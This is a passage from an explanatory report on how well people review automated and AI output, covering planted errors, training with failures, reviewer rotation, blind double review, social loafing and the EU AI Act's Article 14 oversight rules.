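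Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift grew by about 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in how common targets were. At that rate, raising the share of errors from 0.5% to 2.5% would loosen a reviewer's criterion by only about 0.1 standard deviations. The real change could be bigger, because few experiments used such low rates. In the baggage-like search task described earlier, misses rose more when prevalence fell from 10% to 1% than when it fell from 50% to 10%. Even so, a few planted errors scattered through the week may do little to change what a reviewer expects to see.

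Some researchers have changed people's expectations by giving them false feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which people became better at detecting rare targets after being told that some of their correct "no target" answers were misses. When Kunar and colleagues exaggerated people's misses in a mammography task, those people became too ready to report a target. A hospital that gave its radiologists false feedback would probably lose their trust once they found out, but if it planted errors, it would have genuine misses to report.

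*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials (planted test cases) did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

### Training with a system that fails

The bursts taught people that targets might be common, but not that a machine could fail. Bahner and colleagues tested whether people need to see the failures for themselves. They trained 23 engineering students on the life-support simulation and told all of them that the automated aid could fail and that they should check it. For about half of the students, the aid also gave no alarm for two of the ten faults in training. After each 20-minute training unit, the experimenter told them how well they had detected the faults.

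In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed two more faults and then gave one wrong diagnosis. The table compares how the groups handled the missed alarms.

| | Saw missed alarms in training | Only heard a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 18% | 22% |

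The difference at the first missed alarm is large, even for such small groups. By the second, the students who had only heard a warning had been through a failure themselves, and they did almost as well as the others. Training with failures may therefore teach people only what they would learn from the system's first real mistake, but they learn it before anyone gets hurt.

The students did not apply the lesson to the aid's diagnoses, however, and 74% of them accepted the wrong one. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. People who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look for faults more often when the aid was silent. A radiologist would therefore need to see the tool both miss a bleed and mark a harmless spot as blood.

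Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported in 2008 that exposing people to rare automation failures during training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. About 21% of participants in that experiment still accepted a wrong diagnosis, according to *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*.

### Trust and lasting effects

Seeing a tool fail could make a reviewer trust it too little and overrule it when it is right. In the larger life-support experiment, the students' trust returned to its starting level about 20 correct diagnoses after one early failure, but they continued their extra checking even then. This suggests that people can come to rely on a good tool again without giving up their checks.

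That session lasted only two hours, however. Among the programmers who reviewed a coding agent's work, the extra alertness after a visible failure may have disappeared after a single correct task. An organization that runs one training day a year assumes the effect lasts far longer than these experiments could show. Continuous programs such as threat image projection don't depend on that assumption, but they give reviewers more chances to learn what a planted error looks like.

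Reviewers may also learn less from a planted error than from a real failure. A radiologist who learns that the tool missed a bleed has a reason to check the tool. If she learns only that she failed a test, she may start watching for tests instead. A hospital that plants the tool's own past mistakes can truthfully tell her that the case was a test and that the tool once got it wrong.

The results are less certain to correct a radiologist's confidence, since ordinary feedback did little or nothing to reduce overconfidence among the programmers or in the jurors experiment. The hospital could ask her to estimate her catch rate before showing her the real one, so that she can't easily decide afterwards that she had expected it.

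Secret tests can also damage trust in the employer, particularly if a manager punishes someone for missing three planted errors out of ten. Catching seven out of ten is compatible with a true catch rate from 40% to 89%. The hospital can tell its radiologists that it plants errors and how it will use the results, without telling them when to expect one.

### Planted errors for reviewers of AI output

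To measure how well people review AI output, researchers have planted errors such as the dangerous command in Anthropic's coding study and the silent defects in the programmers' tasks. The studies were short experiments rather than ongoing workplace programs.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes that organizations keep measuring how well people review software that AI systems write, defend and test. An organization would track how many planted errors its reviewers catch over time, compare how often they override the AI with the AI's measured error rate, and periodically test how many errors they can find without the AI's help. Ghanem reports no experiment, so it is not yet known whether organizations that track these measures catch more errors.

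The proposal includes a ratio that could reveal whether planted errors are too easy:

ρ = share of the AI's own errors that the reviewer misses / share of independently planted errors that she misses

Suppose a programmer misses 20% of planted bugs but 40% of the AI's own bugs. Then ρ is 2, and her 80% catch rate on planted bugs overstates her 60% catch rate on the AI's own. Ghanem intends ρ to show whether a reviewer shares the system's blind spots. The programmer might share them if she read the AI's explanation of its code first and adopted its assumptions. Ghanem predicts that ρ will be lower for people who record their own judgment before seeing the machine's.

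To calculate ρ, the organization needs examples of the AI's own errors that it found without the same reviewer's help, perhaps by having experts audit randomly chosen work. A collection of errors that reviewers have already caught would leave out those hardest to notice.

Catch rates are harder to measure with real errors than with planted ones. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a US defense research agency, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws, a catch rate of 86%. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about, but their catch rate for real flaws can't be calculated because nobody knows how many the software contained.

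Ghanem also warns that an adversary who learns a set of test flaws can prepare for them, and recommends keeping the set secret and changing it regularly. This would also make it harder for reviewers to learn the style of the planted errors. These precautions may be especially important if one AI model writes all of an organization's planted bugs, since reviewers could learn to recognize that model's habits and still miss the mistakes of the system they are checking.

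## Rotation and second reviewers

Suppose a test with planted errors shows that a radiologist catches only half of the bleeds her tool misses. The hospital could rotate her duties or ask a colleague to read the same scans.

People use the word "rotation" for three practices, which suit different problems.

| Practice | Example | Problem it could address |
|---|---|---|
| Short turns | She checks the tool's reports for half an hour, then does other work | Fatigue and the vigilance decrement |
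| Changing reviewers | A different radiologist takes over the tool every six months | Settled expectations about the tool |
| Alternating doing and reviewing | She reads some scans without the tool | Loss of skill |

A manager who chooses the wrong one may gain little, since a coffee break won't change a radiologist's opinion of her tool.

### Short turns

The classic evidence for short turns comes from Norman Mackworth's dial-watching experiments. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance, unlike those who watched without a break.

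People who inspect images don't always decline in this way. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had 60 people search 320 simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E over about an hour. The letter appeared in 10% of the images. Participants' average time per image fell from 8.8 seconds in the first quarter of the task to 6.9 seconds in the last, but the number of targets they found did not change significantly, so there was little decline for shorter turns to prevent.

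Applying either result to AI review is an extrapolation. Mackworth's watchers had nothing to do between signals, but a radiologist has to judge every scan. Short turns also suit separate items, such as scans or invoices, better than one long task. Someone who takes over supervising a coding agent halfway through has to work out what it has done and what it is about to do.

### Changing who reviews

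In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, a June 2026 article on banks that use AI agents, consultant Leigh Coney recommends that companies rotate AI reviews among teams, appoint a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for verification errors, and periodically bring in outside experts, who lack the familiarity that breeds complacency. The article reports no test of whether these measures help reviewers catch more errors.

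Rotation has a longer history in company auditing. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy reported in 2004 that fraudulent accounts were more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's work for an American company, and they found no evidence that long relationships made fraud more likely. New auditors may not yet know where a company's accounts are weak. But American law did not require these companies to change audit firms, and a company with something to hide may be more likely to switch.

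Italy required companies to change auditors after at most nine years. Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta found that Italian auditors were more conservative in their last three years, when they could no longer hope for reappointment. That benefit is unlikely to carry over to AI review, because a radiologist doesn't depend on the tool for her next contract, but the harm from losing someone who knows the system's weaknesses probably would.

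An invented example shows how a hospital might weigh fresh judgment against lost knowledge. Suppose a new reviewer catches 60% of the tool's errors in her first month, while she learns how it fails, and 80% after that. From the seventh month, complacency lowers her catch rate to 70%. If the hospital changes reviewers every six months, its average catch rate is 77%. The average falls to 73% if it changes them every three months, because more time is spent learning, or every twelve, because each reviewer is complacent for half her term. Giving each newcomer a list of the tool's known mistakes on her first day could reduce the number of errors missed when reviewers change often.

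Rotation does little if the newcomer hears that the tool is never wrong. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* had been on the ship for less than six weeks, but he trusted its electronic map as firmly as if he had used it for years. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) write in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* that the fixed views Ellen Langer described form when someone first encounters a device in a particular setting. A newcomer who first hears about the tool from a colleague who praises it may therefore start with the belief that rotation was meant to remove.

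A radiologist who has seen 400 clean scans in a row would estimate, by the clerk's method, that the tool is wrong on 1 in 402, or about 0.25%. A successor who accepts her record would make the same estimate. If an independent audit of 500 past reports found three missed bleeds, anyone who started from those results would estimate 4 in 502, or 0.8%, more than three times as high. But the audit would have changed the first radiologist's estimate too, even if the hospital had not replaced her.

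### Returning to manual work

In the best-known experiment on alternating between doing and reviewing, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, 1996) gave participants three 30-minute sessions on the flight simulation with the engine gauges. An automated routine monitored the gauges for the first 40 minutes, and participants caught few of the faults it missed.

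One group then watched the gauges without the routine for ten minutes before it took over again. In a second group, only members whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did the same. The routine stayed on throughout for other participants. Both groups that had worked manually caught significantly more of the routine's failures afterward.

The manual period may have led to this improvement by drawing people's attention back to the gauges or reminding them how often faults occurred. Someone working by hand has to deal with every fault, not just the few that the routine misses. They therefore see faults often, much as people saw targets often during the bursts that made them more willing to report rare ones. Lost skill can't easily explain the improvement, because people would hardly forget how to spot an off-centre pointer in 40 minutes.

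The improvement is good evidence that a short period of manual work can help, but the experiment followed people for only 40 minutes afterwards. A radiologist who reads one scan unaided each morning might gain less, particularly if that scan is normal.

In a 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues tested whether people perform worse when they switch back to manual work. Eighteen young adults did ten minutes by hand, ten with one of their tasks automated and ten by hand again, and repeated this cycle four times. Their performance did not drop significantly after the automated periods, and it did not differ significantly from that of six others who never had a task automated. But with only six people for each automated task, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate decline.

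In another experiment in the report, the routine stopped working for the last 20 minutes, so participants had to catch every fault themselves. People who had worked with a steady routine improved but still caught fewer faults than those who had used a changing one. Manual work may therefore weaken, but not eliminate, a habit of looking elsewhere.

The argument that alternation maintains skills depends on other evidence. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites several studies in which systems that shift tasks between people and machines helped maintain skills that heavy automation erodes. In the Polish colonoscopy study, however, doctors began to find fewer growths even though they were still doing some examinations without AI. The unaided work may have slowed the decline, but we can't tell because the study had no group that always used AI.

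Marcin Romańczyk, one of the study's leaders, suspects that the doctors had become used to looking for the green box that the software draws around a suspicious area, though the researchers had not collected data on the cause. Fortune (2025) reports that he compared them to drivers who rely on satellite navigation. If Romańczyk is right, unaided examinations may need to include deliberate practice in searching, with feedback on what the doctor missed.

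### When two reviewers miss the same error

A second reviewer helps only with errors that the first one misses. Let *m* be the chance that a reviewer misses an error, and suppose it is the same for both reviewers. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss an error is *m*². If they tend to miss the same errors, it is higher:

P(both miss) = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

*r* is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same errors. Both reviewers miss a share *m*² of errors in the first case and *m* in the second, and the difference is *m* − *m*² = *m*(1 − *m*).

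If each of two reviewers misses 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both. If the correlation between their misses (*r*) is 0.5, the figure is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. Out of 1,000 errors, the second reviewer therefore reduces the number missed from 200 to 40 if the misses are independent, but only to 120 if *r* is 0.5. At that correlation, an error that gets past the first reviewer has a 60% chance of getting past the second.

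Misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose three-quarters of a tool's errors are easy to spot, and each reviewer misses 5% of those. The rest are hard, and each reviewer misses 65% of them. Each reviewer then misses 20% overall. If they read the scans separately, about 11% of the errors still get past both of them, an *r* of about 0.4.

The correlation can rise further if the two radiologists share training or trust in the tool, or if both see the tool's report and it draws their attention away from the same bleed. A hospital could reduce the correlation by having one of them judge the scan before seeing the report, or by pairing radiologists with different specialties.

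### Blind review

In a blind review, the second reviewer can't see what the first one decided. Cymek tested this in the experiment with the simulated mammograms by telling some participants that they were working alone and others that they were the first or second inspector in a pair. The computers were not actually connected. Cymek combined the supposed partners' results afterwards and counted a target as found if either person had marked it.

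People working alone found 40% of the targets, while the blind pairs found 71%. Within the pairs, first inspectors found 50% and second inspectors 46%, so the pairs would have found about 73% if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses was therefore only about 0.07. It would probably be higher for real mammograms, because cancers vary more in difficulty than copies of the same letter. The pairs also raised an average of 3.0 false alarms, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

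In a second experiment, the second inspectors could see the first inspector's marks. They searched the images for significantly less time than the first inspectors did, but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone. Showing second reviewers the earlier marks can therefore be useful, but a manager who sees the second reviewer's signature might assume that they searched more than they did.

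Studies of real breast screening, which Cymek summarises, found smaller benefits from double reading, in which two radiologists read the same mammogram. Some reported a small increase in cancers found, and another reported no increase. In a further study, the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers found. Blind readers found marginally more cancers than open readers but also raised slightly more false alarms.

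This evidence comes from people searching images for targets, so it may not apply directly to AI review. Two radiologists who see the same misleading AI report are not fully independent, even if neither knows the other's decision.

### Relying on the other reviewer

A second reviewer can also make the first one less careful through social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. Each person may reasonably think that one careful check is enough and that someone else is doing it.

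Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, looked for this in 36 people who ran a simulated chemical plant. An automated system diagnosed the state of each reaction chamber, and participants could check a diagnosis by opening two readings. They did two other tasks at the same time. Some worked alone, while others believed that a partner was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's performance counted. The system made no errors, but participants had heard that it might.

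People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while those with a partner checked 85. People with partners checked slightly less as the 48 minutes went on, while those working alone checked slightly more. An average of 125 diagnoses were checked by at least one partner, which was not significantly better than one person working alone.

Two people who each checked 112 diagnoses independently would have covered about 137 together. The pairs covered fewer because each person checked fewer. Two people who each checked 85 at random would have covered only about 119. Blind review would not have solved this, because partners already couldn't see each other's checks.

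*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments on shared monitoring of automation. People who shared the monitoring and did not expect individual feedback found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person. When people who shared the monitoring expected individual feedback, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person. An organization that adds second reviewers should therefore record each person's catch rate, not just the team's.

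Social loafing raises *m* in the formula. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors alone but 30% with a partner. If *r* is 0.5, both miss the same error 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5% of the time. The hospital then pays for two radiologists but misses about as many errors as it would with one working alone.

Adding more people could make matters worse. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studies the safety of nuclear facilities, in which each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. In that calculation, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

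Social loafing doesn't occur in every pair. Cymek found no sign of it in the blind mammogram experiment, where participants had only one task. Competing tasks, like those in the flight simulation, may make it easier to neglect the shared one. The partner's reliability can matter too. In a document-checking experiment that Cymek describes, second readers spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable.

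Someone who checks AI output may already be a second reviewer, with the machine as the first. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had people look for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had inspected them. According to the British Psychological Society, those who worked with the robot seemed to search less attentively, although they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. A second radiologist added to a scan that a tool has already read can rely on both the tool and the first radiologist.

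### Double-checks by nurses

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines, so researchers can study how double-checking works in practice. Westbrook, Li and colleagues, in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses they gave. The nurses did some form of complete double-check for 93.5% of those doses, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse shared information that could influence the other's answer.

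When the rules required a double-check, doing one was not significantly linked to fewer errors. When the rules didn't require one, doses that nurses chose to double-check had 29% lower odds of an error. Nurses may have judged well which doses were worth double-checking, or more careful nurses may have asked for a second look more often. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

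Double-checks can work under better conditions. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses identified more errors than one in a simulation. But Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* describes a hospital that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines. In an evaluation covering 40 months and 4,417 children, errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase.

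These nurses were mostly checking each other rather than an AI system. The lesson that carries over most easily is that requiring two signatures doesn't produce two independent checks. A busy programmer who asks a colleague to approve an AI agent's change may likewise explain why the change is fine before the colleague has read it.

### When reviewers disagree

Blind reviewers will sometimes disagree, so an organization has to decide in advance what happens next. If a flag from either reviewer is enough to stop an output, the pair catches more errors but also stops more correct outputs. If both must flag it, the pair stops fewer correct outputs but misses more errors. A third reviewer can also settle disagreements.

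The table assumes 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Each reviewer catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs, and all their mistakes are independent.

| Rule for stopping an output | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct outputs stopped (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer flags it, with no second reviewer | 16 | 49 |
| Either of two reviewers flags it | 19 | 96 |
| Both reviewers flag it | 13 | 2 |
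| A third reviewer decides if the two disagree | 18 | 7 |

For bleeds in the head, stopping a report whenever either radiologist flags it is probably worth the extra work. For invoices, a third opinion may be better, since it catches two more errors than one reviewer would and wrongly stops far fewer payments. But the third reviewer would have to look at about 100 of the 1,000 outputs, and she would never see an error that both others had approved. She should judge the output before she learns which colleague flagged it, or she may side with the more senior one.

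### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act deals with both automation bias and second reviewers. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official text that includes the 2026 amendments, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing those systems "to remain aware" that they may tend to rely on the output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.

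Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. In the flight simulation with faulty directives, training about specific errors helped, but a reminder to verify did not. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the law also places responsibility for this awareness on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The provider controls the system's design, but the organization using it controls the reviewers' incentives and working conditions, which can also cause automation bias. That organization must choose competent reviewers, but Article 14 doesn't make it responsible for their awareness of the bias.

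Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. Proving that a reviewer was biased may require knowing what the correct decision would have been, and people can reasonably disagree about that for many decisions.

Article 14 requires two reviewers only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The user of such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

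Because both people must confirm a match, either can stop a wrong one. If each person confirms 20% of false matches, both confirm 4% when their mistakes are independent and 12% when the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5. The word "separately" in Article 14 suggests that each person must do their own check, but the article doesn't explicitly bar the second person from seeing the first one's conclusion. The requirement doesn't help when the system fails to recognize someone, because there is no match to confirm.

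These rules don't apply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. They will apply from August 2, 2028, to high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

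Technical standards could make the awareness duty more specific, and Laux and Ruschemeier propose that these standards refer to current research on automation bias. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.
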